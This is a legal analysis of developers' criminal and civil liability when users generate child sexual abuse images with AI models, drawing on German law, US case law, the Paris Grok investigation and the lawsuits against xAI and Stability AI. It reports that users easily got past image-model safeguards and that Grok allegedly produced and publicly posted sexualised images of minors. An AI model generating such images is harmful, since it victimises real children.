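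This rule is stricter on open-weight developers than it may seem, because the test applies when each user downloads the model, which may be years after its release. A developer who published a model in 2023 with the best safeguards of that year, and still offers the same file in 2026, could fall short of the standard for a new user. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn researchers in particular about permanent archives, which may not let them correct or withdraw a file.

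The study leaves "state of the art" largely undefined. Its recommendations include removing illegal images from training data, testing models before release and monitoring their use afterwards, but developers cannot monitor a model running on a user's own computer. A court would therefore have to decide whether an open-weight developer meets the standard by taking every measure possible for such a model, or whether the developer already accepts too much risk by releasing the weights. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to prefer hosted models, but they do not conclude that an open release is criminal in itself.

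### Changes to the model and its purpose

If another company or person modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further from the user's crime, so its intent is harder to prove. It can still be liable, because the court has to look at what each party contributed. The same reasoning applies when one company develops a model and another offers it in an app.

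A model's stated purpose usually makes no difference to its developer's criminal liability. In principle, the same rules apply to the developers of a furniture model and a model for fashion advertising. However, if a developer advertises that a model can produce nude images, a prosecutor can use this as evidence of intent, especially when other facts suggest misuse. Such advertising does not prove intent by itself, since nude images of adults are usually lawful. Some small add-on files, found particularly on the darknet, adapt an ordinary image model to produce CSAM. The lawyers had no doubt about the intent of someone who supplies one of these files.

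German law treats artistic images more leniently than realistic ones. A user who generates a cartoon-like image without meaning to distribute it commits no offence, so there is no crime for the provider to assist. If he does mean to distribute it, he may be committing an offence. Because the provider rarely knows what a user intends, it can't remove the legal risk just by restricting a model to drawings.

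The form of release matters to liability because the provider of a hosted model may have to act once it learns that users are making CSAM. Conditional intent reduces any incentive this creates to avoid looking for misuse, because a company can accept a risk without knowing about any particular image. Hosting also helps the defence of a provider that uses its control over the model to stop the misuse.

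### Storing, sharing and selling the images

A hosted service may keep the user's images, let him share them or sell the data. Each of these can lead to further offences.

Storing CSAM does not by itself make a provider guilty. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a company that stores illegal content for users as long as it has no actual knowledge of the content and removes it promptly once it finds out. This protection may not apply to image generators, because the Act refers to information "provided by a recipient of the service". A prosecutor could argue that the user provided only a written request and the company's model provided the picture.

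A provider that offers a sharing function could be charged with helping to distribute CSAM if it knows what users are sharing and allows it. Its liability depends partly on details such as whether the service publishes the images itself or only lets users send links to them. Selling users' histories is riskier, because a provider that knows the data contains CSAM and sells it is distributing the material itself and could be guilty as a main offender.

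The lawyers also considered section 127 of the Criminal Code, a fairly new provision that makes it an offence to run a criminal trading platform online. It might apply to a site where people obtain and share models made for generating CSAM, but the courts have not yet settled its scope. A separate youth protection law could apply to any provider that makes harmful media available to minors.

### Who could be convicted in Germany

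German criminal law punishes only individuals, on the theory that a company has no consciousness and so cannot decide to break the law. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge the person legally responsible for the company, such as its chief executive, and prove that this person had the necessary intent. This may be easier at a small start-up, where the same person may have written the code, read the complaints and decided to launch, than at a large company, where knowledge of the danger may be spread among safety staff who had no say in the decision. German authorities can also impose administrative fines on a company when its managers commit offences.

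Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that employed programmers would generally not be the ones held liable, but they also warn that any contributor whose actions enabled the misuse might be. These statements are hard to reconcile, and an engineer who knowingly built a feature for making CSAM could hardly rely on the first statement.

German case law on ordinary business services also makes convictions less likely than the study might suggest. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, has held that a supplier becomes an accessory if he knows that his customer's sole aim is to commit a crime. If he merely thinks it possible that the customer will misuse an ordinary service, he normally commits no offence, unless the risk is so high that he is in effect choosing to support someone evidently inclined to commit the crime. An open-weight developer could rely on this rule because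 it knows almost nothing about who downloads its model. The operator of a nudification app that advertises with pictures of schoolgirls would find it much harder to do so.

One precedent is discouraging for providers. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the internet service to access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, legislation did not give providers legal certainty until 2007. The case shows that German prosecutors and judges have been willing to treat providing a general-purpose service as a crime while the technology was new.

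### What an American defendant must know

US federal law also requires a guilty state of mind, which its main CSAM statutes express with the word "knowingly". The leading case on its meaning is *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). Rubin Gottesman's company sold and shipped pornographic videotapes that featured the actress Traci Lords before she turned 18. Read literally, the statute required a defendant to knowingly ship a film, but did not clearly require him to know that the performer was a minor.

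The Supreme Court rejected the literal reading because it would make a pharmacist guilty for developing a customer's film and returning it without looking, if the pictures showed child abuse. A courier who delivered a sealed box of such film would also be guilty. The Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew both that the material was sexually explicit and that it showed a minor.

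The operator of a hosted model is similar to the pharmacist, who uses equipment that turns what the customer supplies into a picture and has not looked at the result. An AI company may automatically process millions of images a day, most of which no employee sees. Unless someone at the company learns what an image shows, prosecutors will find it hard to prove that the company knowingly distributed or possessed it.

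Deliberate ignorance is not a defence, however. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court said that a court may treat such ignorance as knowledge only if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A company that switched off its CSAM detection because it kept finding CSAM would be in serious danger under this test. A company that had never built a detector would be in such danger only if prosecutors could show that it had avoided building one in order not to know.

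The obscenity offence in section 1466A, which covers wholly synthetic images, also requires knowledge. Under *Hamling v. United States* (1974), a defendant in an obscenity case must know the character and content of the material, but need not know it is legally obscene. An executive who had seen the images could not defend himself by saying his lawyers thought they were lawful.

### Helping a crime under American law

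Section 2 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if he had committed it himself. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a marijuana deal in which someone fired a gun. An accessory must take an active step to further the crime and must intend to help the whole crime happen. Someone who helped with the drug deal was therefore not guilty of the more serious firearms offence unless he knew about the gun early enough to walk away.

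An AI provider takes an active step by supplying or running the model, but its intent is harder to establish. In *Rosemond*, the Court treated a person who joins a crime knowing its full character as intending it, but it was discussing active participants. In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether a gun dealer would be guilty if he sold to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". An AI company that keeps serving a user after learning that he makes CSAM would be in much the same position as the gun dealer.

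Two older cases suggest where courts might draw the line, although both concerned conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans were not conspirators merely because they knew their goods would go to illegal distillers. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have prescribed. The company had encouraged large orders with discounts and had continued after a warning from the authorities. The Court stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted drug open to abuse.

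A general-purpose image model is more like the sugar, because most of its uses are lawful. A tool made for undressing people in photographs has few innocent uses and is closer to the morphine. A prosecutor would still have to show that the operator's intent extended to images of children, because an operator may design a nudification app to produce unlawful images of adults without intending CSAM. Advertisements showing young-looking girls, or complaints from schools that the operator ignored, could provide evidence of that intent.

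The Supreme Court took a narrow view of a manufacturer's responsibility in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers sell weapons illegally to traffickers, alleging that the companies failed to impose controls and kept supplying dealers they knew broke the law. The suit was civil but depended on the federal law of aiding and abetting crimes. The Court unanimously found the allegations insufficient because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had assisted, and a failure to do more to prevent crime is rarely enough to make someone an accessory.

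German and American law differ most in how they treat missing safeguards. A German court may treat them as evidence that a provider accepted the crime. An American court would normally see them as inaction or indifference, neither of which amounts to an intent to help. An American prosecutor would need further evidence, such as a feature added to attract offenders or an employee's message welcoming them as customers.

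### Two civil cases about general-purpose services

Civil cases about online services support the same conclusion. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove it, and used algorithms that recommended its posts.

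The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found only that the companies had offered the same service to everyone and failed to stop some people from abusing it. The algorithms treated the group's posts like any others. But the Court said a company might still be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

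An AI provider could argue that, like Twitter, it offers one service to everybody. But an image generator makes the illegal picture itself, whereas Twitter did not film the Islamic State's videos. This much closer connection to the crime makes the provider's help more substantial, which weakens one of the main reasons for the result in *Taamneh*, though it doesn't prove that the provider meant to help.

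The Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a company is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe is not enough.

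On this test, a general-purpose image generator would escape liability unless its owner promoted the illegal use. A site offering a model trained to produce CSAM would be liable. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that Cox had forbidden infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and closed some accounts, and that these facts supported its case. By contrast, on the German study's analysis, a similar ban in Germany might help to show that the company had foreseen the crime.

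*Cox* is only a loose guide to criminal law, however. Justice Thomas based his opinion partly on the fact that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and said that Congress usually creates such liability expressly when it wants it. Congress has done so for federal crimes in section 2. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to limiting liability to two categories, and would have left room for ordinary aiding and abetting. A prosecutor in a CSAM case could therefore argue that knowingly helping an identified offender can still be a crime, even though it is no longer enough for liability under copyright law.

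### Whether the operator itself makes or distributes the image

A prosecutor could treat the operator of a hosted model as the main offender, which would avoid the need to prove that the operator intended to help the user. This is a reasonable argument because, although the user types a sentence, the company's software generates the picture on the company's computers and sends it to him. In ordinary language, the company has produced and distributed an image. The argument is stronger for the pictures that Grok posted publicly on X under its own account.

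The operator would naturally argue that the user made the image with its equipment. A US federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in copyright law in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), which concerned a cable company that let customers record television programmes on its central servers. The court held that the customer made the copy, because he chose the programme and pressed the button. This reasoning fits image generators less well, because a generator supplies almost all the detail of the picture, including some that the user never requested, whereas the recording service copied a programme that the customer had selected. Criminal courts are not bound by the copyright rule in any case.

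Even if a court accepted that the operator produced the image, it would still have to find that the operator did so knowingly. Federal law punishes a person who "knowingly produces" a morphed image with intent to distribute it, and section 1466A also requires knowing production. The software has no state of mind that the law recognises, and its operator usually does not know about a given image. The older offence of using a child to make pornography can apply even if the defendant did not know the child's age, and the Supreme Court noted in *X-Citement Video* that people who film children are well placed to check it. But that offence requires a real minor to take part in sexual conduct, so it does not cover an image generated entirely by a model.

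Once someone at the operator knows about a specific image, prosecutors may not need to rely on aiding and abetting. If a moderator identifies CSAM in a public post and the company decides to leave it up, they could charge knowing distribution or possession. Grok's record is harder to assess. By their own account, X Corp. and xAI knew of the problem before Grok's output peaked, but a prosecutor would need to connect that general knowledge to particular files that meet the statutory definition.

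A judge might eventually decide that general knowledge is enough when a company runs a system that it knows will produce more CSAM within hours. The pharmacist's case is different because he had no reason to suspect any particular roll of film. If he knew that one roll in every thousand showed child abuse and still returned them all unopened, he would seem much less innocent. No Supreme Court decision has settled whether a defendant "knowingly" distributes illegal material when he is certain that some of the items he distributes contain it but does not know which ones.

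### Convicting a company in the United States

American prosecutors can charge the company itself. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates to a customer. A company is guilty of a crime that its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee does not have to be an executive, and some courts have convicted companies whose employees disobeyed express instructions.

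A company is normally still liable only if some person had guilty knowledge that the law can attribute to it. This is hard to establish if one employee knew that a model produced CSAM, another knew that the safeguards had been turned off and a third approved the launch. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this, particularly where the crime requires intent. Combining employees' knowledge can show what the company knew, but it can't easily show that anyone meant to help an offender.

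A convicted company faces fines and perhaps court supervision, while its managers go to prison only if prosecutors prove their personal guilt. Still, the American rule makes it easier to hold a large organisation liable than the German rule does, because prosecutors can rely on a junior employee's crime. This partly offsets the stricter American test for accessories.

### Prosecutions so far

No developer, fine-tuner or nudification operator appears to have been convicted because a user made CSAM with its model. In January 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider, though a prosecution of a small operator may have gone unnoticed. People who work in AI have faced charges, but for different conduct. KSL's *AI technology worker in Utah faces 10 felonies* concerns a man accused of creating abuse images himself, using the faces of real children.

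The Paris investigation of Grok comes closest to testing a provider's liability. French prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 over its algorithms and later added Grok's output. They searched the company's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 (PBS News, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026). Musk and Linda Yaccarino, who ran X until July 2025, did not attend interviews in April. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, according to Newsday (2026), and several offences unrelated to CSAM.

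In May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. That step would not be a conviction or guarantee a trial. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported in late August that Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris cybercrime unit, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

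In March the prosecutors told American authorities that the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes might have been orchestrated to raise the value of X and xAI. If they could prove this, they would not need to infer acceptance from weak safeguards to establish intent, because the companies would have wanted the images to spread. They have not publicly proved it, and a plan to provoke a scandal over deepfakes of adults would not necessarily include CSAM.

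Paris prosecutors have used the theory of complicity against other online services. Fortune notes that Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, faces preliminary charges for allegedly allowing crimes on it, including the distribution of CSAM. The manager of Coco, a French-language website that closed in 2024, is accused of complicity in spreading CSAM. Both cases concern services that carried what users sent each other. The Grok investigation raises the question of whether a company is more culpable when its own system makes the image.

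In Germany, Steffen Herbold, who led the Passau research, told Haimerl in January that protective measures must be effective and up to date. He doubted that xAI had done enough by limiting its image tools to paying customers, since users could still easily get round the safeguards. He did not say that anyone at xAI had committed a crime. His team thought prosecutions were more likely against people who build products for pornographic uses, because they already know their market is legally risky. Some legislatures have made such cases easier to bring by creating offences aimed at the tool itself, so prosecutors do not have to prove the supplier's part in a particular user's crime.

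## Civil claims by victims against developers

Victims have been suing AI companies since January 2026. Civil claims have a lower standard of proof than criminal charges, and some don't require the company to have known about a particular image. But victims have to show that the company caused their injuries, even though someone else chose the photograph and typed the request. In the United States, they must also overcome a Section 230 defense. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the largest of these cases to test that law.

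### The Tennessee plaintiffs

On 16 March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in a federal court in San Jose, California. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, set out the allegations in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026). In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told one of the girls that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her on Discord, a chat platform. The acquaintance had allegedly made them from ordinary photographs, including what looked like her yearbook picture. The same Discord server held images of at least 18 other girls, many of them from her school. Police arrested the acquaintance later that month. The plaintiffs say he had also traded their images on other services for sexual material of other children.

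He allegedly made the images through another company's app on his phone. Police told one girl's mother that the app used xAI's technology. The plaintiffs allege that the app's operator had bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers produced the images. They make these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that they think them true but cannot yet prove them. They reason that because xAI has not released the model for others to run, any app built on Grok has to send its requests to xAI.

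In July the lawyers added two plaintiffs who say that adults used Grok itself to make the images. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties whose stepfather allegedly turned one photograph of her, aged about 11, into roughly 7,000 sexual images and videos. In February xAI sent a single report about him to NCMEC. The plaintiffs allege that the report left out the generated images and his IP address, and that xAI ignored investigators' repeated requests for them. Jane Doe 5 was 14 in the graduation photograph that a classmate's adult relative allegedly used.

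The July complaint also names Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight Stable Diffusion models. Lieff Cabraser describes two proposed nationwide classes, one for each company, with Tennessee subclasses. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and an injunction requiring better safeguards. No court appears to have ruled on whether their claims are legally sound or whether they can represent a class.

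### Suing under the criminal statutes

Section 2255 of the federal criminal code, known as Masha's Law, lets victims of certain crimes against children sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The crimes include producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. Section 2252A(f) separately allows anyone "aggrieved" by a CSAM offence to seek damages and an injunction. Neither section requires a conviction, but the victim must prove that the defendant committed the crime with the required mental state.

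*Doe v. Boland*, the 2012 appeals court decision on morphed images, was a civil claim by victims. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, had altered stock photographs of two children to use as exhibits when defending people accused of possessing child pornography. The court upheld an award of $150,000 to each child, reasoning that such images injure children even if they never see them. A victim of a morphed image therefore doesn't have to prove the monetary value of her distress. However, xAI will argue that, unlike Boland, it did not know what it was making.

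The Tennessee plaintiffs accuse xAI of committing the crimes itself. They allege that Grok produced the images on xAI's servers, and that xAI possessed them there and distributed them by sending them to the user. This approach avoids a problem with suing a company for aiding and abetting. Section 2255 does not mention that kind of liability, and in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to read it into a civil statute that did not mention it. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that xAI acted "knowingly", and xAI can compare itself to the pharmacist in *X-Citement Video* who returns photographs without looking at them, just as it could in a criminal case.

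According to the complaint, the three Tennessee girls' images were made between late July and December 2025. Most or all of them therefore predate the public scandal over Grok, so the girls' lawyers will need earlier evidence of what xAI knew. They point to its promotion of a "spicy mode" and to a September 2025 article about xAI workers who reviewed explicit and disturbing content. Jane Doe 4's lawyers have stronger evidence, because xAI's report to NCMEC shows that it had detected a suspicious request about her. If an employee read that request and the stepfather could still use Grok afterwards, her lawyers would have evidence that xAI knew about a particular offender. An automated report that nobody read would be weaker evidence.

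Jane Doe 4 has a different problem under section 2255, which covers a person who was a victim "while a minor". She was an adult when her stepfather allegedly made the images. The federal definition of an identifiable minor includes an adult whose childhood photograph someone has altered, which suggests that Congress wanted to protect people like her. The federal appeals court that covers California also accepted in *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023) that republishing an image after the child has grown up can cause a new injury, but the alleged offence in that case began when the plaintiff was a baby. Section 2252A(f) is a safer basis for Jane Doe 4's claim because it doesn't include the words "while a minor", though it doesn't offer the fixed $150,000 in damages.

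xAI can also dispute whether every image is CSAM. Some of the Tennessee images allegedly show the girls nude but not engaged in a sexual act, so the plaintiffs must prove a "lascivious" display. They argue that the poses are unnatural for the settings, such as a public beach, and that the only purpose was sexual. American courts commonly consider both factors.

The amount at stake depends on whether a court awards damages per victim or per violation. In their complaint, the plaintiffs describe the award as $150,000 per victim but then request that sum per violation. For Jane Doe 4, treating each of 7,000 images as a violation would produce more than $1 billion. The per-victim reading fits the statute better, because section 2255 sets one sum for a person and does not provide for multiplying it by the number of files. Even on that reading, a class of a thousand victims would be entitled to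 $150 million.

### Trafficking and likeness claims

The trafficking claim is harder to support on the facts. Section 1595 of the federal criminal code lets a victim sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. "Should have known" is easier for a plaintiff to prove than actual knowledge. But sex trafficking of a child involves causing her to engage in a commercial sex act, meaning one for which somebody receives something of value. The offenders allegedly traded the plaintiffs' images for other images, which could count as value. However, no sex act took place, so a court would have to treat a fabricated picture of one as the act itself.

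The plaintiffs also rely on a California law against knowingly using a person's likeness in a product, or to advertise one, without the person's consent or, for a child, a parent's. The law fits most naturally when a company picks a face for its packaging. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that xAI knowingly "used" their faces when a customer uploaded them. If they succeed, the minimum award is only $750, though they could also claim their actual losses and the profits xAI made from the use.

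A 2022 federal law lets people sue those who share their intimate images without consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to deepfakes and other sexual forgeries of identifiable people. Victims could seek fixed damages of at least $150,000 from people who share or solicit such forgeries, or who knowingly make them intending to share them. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, but it needs the approval of the House of Representatives to become law. The bill would help victims less against developers than against the people who make or post images, because a victim suing a developer would still have to show that the company knowingly produced or shared the forgery.

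### Negligence and defective design

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm, but she need not show that it knew of any particular image. The duty is contentious because the common law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who abused young athletes, the California Supreme Court said that such a duty generally requires a special relationship with the victim or the offender. That requirement applies to defendants who merely failed to help, not to those who created the danger. The plaintiffs say xAI created the danger by releasing a product that makes these images.

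A claim for defective design is a strict liability claim. It concerns the product more than the company's conduct, so careful engineering is not in itself a defence. California uses two tests, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Bystanders can also sue, which is essential here because the girls were not using the app.

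The lawyers list safeguards that they call standard in the industry, such as filtering training data, testing before release and checking images before the user sees them. They allege that xAI used none of these when developing Grok, but acknowledge that it instructed the model to avoid CSAM. They also claim that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be reliably prevented from making them of children. If that is right, the only safe design is one that refuses to make any sexual images, and the court must weigh the value of lawful adult material against the danger to children. If filters can in fact stop nearly all CSAM, a company that left them out is in a much weaker position, because it could have used them and still kept its adult customers.

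Competitors' behaviour is useful but mixed evidence. Michigan Public reports that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused to put a woman in a bikini in NPR's tests, but that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their tools in 2025 in ways that let users do this. xAI can therefore argue that its rivals' standards were less settled than the plaintiffs claim, at least for swimwear.

Product liability law developed around machines that injure people physically, which creates two further obstacles for victims. Courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim over a chatbot to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The developer of an image generator will also argue that victims are complaining about the content of a picture. The victims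 can answer that the defect is that the software lets users create nude images of real children.

The injury is also mainly emotional. California allows compensation for serious emotional distress without physical injury if the defendant breached a duty owed directly to the victim. One of the Tennessee girls allegedly slept so badly that she sought medical help. Each victim would have to prove their own distress, so these claims are harder to bring as a class action than claims for a fixed sum.

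### When the user's crime breaks the chain

The plaintiffs suing xAI first need to show that the images would probably not exist without the company's wrongdoing. xAI could argue that a determined offender would have used another model. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Jane Doe 4's stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. If he had tried the others and failed to make the images, that would be strong evidence that a better safeguard would have prevented at least some of the harm. If he also had an unrestricted open-weight model on his computer, xAI's argument would be much stronger.

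A negligent defendant is not liable for everything that follows from its mistake, and a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A security firm that leaves a bank vault open, for example, can still be liable for the money a thief takes.

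The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered cash to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest encouraged listeners to speed, even though the station had not told anyone to do so.

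In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have included a feature it had patented to disable the app while a user was driving. A California appeals court held that the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote for Apple to be liable. By contrast, Georgia's Supreme Court held in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) that the maker of Snapchat could owe a duty to a man injured by a speeding driver, because the app had a filter that displayed the user's speed. Both drivers were plainly at fault, but Snapchat's speed display, unlike FaceTime's video calling, gave users a reason to drive fast.

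A general image editor with strong safeguards is closer to FaceTime. If a user defeats those safeguards with unusual effort, a court could reasonably treat the user's crime as the sole legal cause. Grok's spicy mode is closer to the speed filter, because xAI promoted its ability to make sexual images. The plaintiffs also cite an August 2025 post in which Musk defended the mode by recalling the contest between VHS and Betamax, two videotape formats. They argue that he was referring to the wider supply of pornography on VHS, and that the post is therefore evidence of a commercial motive.

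xAI can fairly reply that it advertised adult content and banned sexual images of children. But the harm only has to be of a kind that the company should have expected. A provider that lets strangers upload photographs and request sexual images should expect some of them to upload photographs of children. On that view, the user's crime is the very risk that made the design unsafe, and it would be odd if it also excused the designer. The same reasoning probably covers the trading of the images afterwards, because offenders often trade such images.

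xAI's alleged silence towards investigators raises a narrower causal question. It could not have caused images that already existed. It may have caused harm if the stepfather made or traded more while police were trying to find him, so the lawyers would need to match the dates of his files with the dates of the unanswered requests.

### Stability AI and the missing link

Stability AI's connection to the images is more distant. The plaintiffs allege that it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain CSAM and released them as open-weight models. Version 2, released in November 2022, was more restricted because the company had removed sexual images from the training data. Some users complained, and the plaintiffs say the company loosened the restrictions in later versions to win them back. The company told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority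 was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

Version 2 is the plaintiffs' best evidence on design, since it shows that Stability AI had already built a more restricted model. The company can use version 2's unpopularity to argue that the restrictions made the product worse for lawful users, while the plaintiffs can use it to argue that the company put sales ahead of children.

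The training allegation is weaker on timing. CyberScoop refers to a Stanford study that found CSAM in the underlying dataset, but that study appeared in December 2023, more than a year after the first public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. To prove that Stability AI knew of the illegal images when it released the model, the plaintiffs need earlier evidence, such as internal messages or warnings from the people who compiled the data.

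More fundamentally, the plaintiffs must show which model made which image. In March they alleged that the app on the Tennessee offender's phone relied on Grok, and in July they added that it relied on Stability AI's tools. Both can be true, because an app can send different requests to different models. The app operator's records could settle this. Without them, each company can argue that the other's model made the image, and the class definitions, which depend on whose model made it, will be difficult to apply.

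If the app did run on Stable Diffusion, the federal claims for producing and possessing CSAM fit Stability AI poorly, because the image could have been generated without passing through its servers. Negligence and defective design fit better. The company would argue that whoever modified the model and built the app broke the chain of causation. The plaintiffs would answer that releasing a model for others to adapt makes their adaptations foreseeable. That argument is reasonable if the app uses the model roughly as released, but much weaker if the app's builder deliberately retrained the model for sexual images.

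### A survivor's claim about training data

In August 2026 a survivor of childhood sexual abuse brought a different kind of claim in the same federal district. Her abuser filmed her from preschool age, and the images have circulated since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*, she alleges that xAI trained Grok on such material and that Grok has generated images depicting her. She is suing under Masha's Law and seeks damages and an injunction for a proposed class of thousands of victims. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that she also alleges xAI reuses Grok's abusive outputs as training data.

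The survivor's claim rests partly on inference. She argues that Grok was probably trained on CSAM posted on X, because xAI's terms allegedly allow it to train on posts there. But permission to use posts does not show that xAI used any particular one, or that its filters failed to remove it. Her lawyers would need xAI's training records, so that someone authorised to handle illegal files could compare the hash values (digital fingerprints) of the training files with those of known abuse images. The lawyers would also have to establish that xAI knew it had such images.

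The survivor also alleges that known hash values from her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. Assessing this claim requires expert evidence. An ordinary hash changes completely when a file changes even slightly, so an exact match would normally indicate a copy of an old file, not a newly generated picture. Other hashes can recognise near-copies, but a near-copy might equally mean that Grok had memorised a training image or that a user had uploaded the original for editing. Logs of the user's request could distinguish the two.

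Image models can memorise some of their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of such images, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. Images that have circulated for twenty years are more likely than most to be duplicated. Still, an output that merely resembles a survivor would prove little, because a model can combine features from many sources.

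If the survivor proves that xAI knowingly kept and trained on her images, she may not need to show that they influenced any output, because possession is itself an offence. She would still have to show personal injury from xAI's possession, which is difficult when thousands of other people have the same files. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), where a man convicted of possessing CSAM had two images of a woman's childhood abuse. It held that he owed her restitution in proportion to his role in her losses, although nobody could trace a specific loss to him. The survivor would not need that calculation if she claimed the fixed award in section 2255.

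### Suits by adults, and the choice of court

Most rulings so far concern procedure and come from cases brought by adults. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a class action filed in California on 23 January, which accuses xAI of choosing to profit from non-consensual sexual images. By the summer it had four named plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them used X and say Grok altered photographs they had posted. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says a relative used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor.

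xAI asked the court to reveal the plaintiffs' names. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on 30 July, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The company also wanted him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, and to move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. It argued that the three users had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. In September he declined to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

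Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success. She sued in New York over sexual images that Grok allegedly made of her, some from photographs of her as a child. In January a federal judge denied her emergency relief but ordered xAI to explain why she should not get an injunction, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). The court later ordered the case moved to Texas. In July a judge refused to delay the move while she challenged it in an appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

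These disputes over where to sue matter less to most child victims. A girl whose classmate uploads her photograph has made no agreement with xAI, so xAI can't easily use its terms to control where she sues. The rulings also don't decide whether xAI is liable to anyone.

Jess Asato, a British Labour member of Parliament, has brought a claim against xAI in the London High Court. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the claim as a test of whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. Under English law, claimants can seek compensation for distress when a company processes their personal data unlawfully, without proving that the company meant to harm them. Americans largely lack this option.

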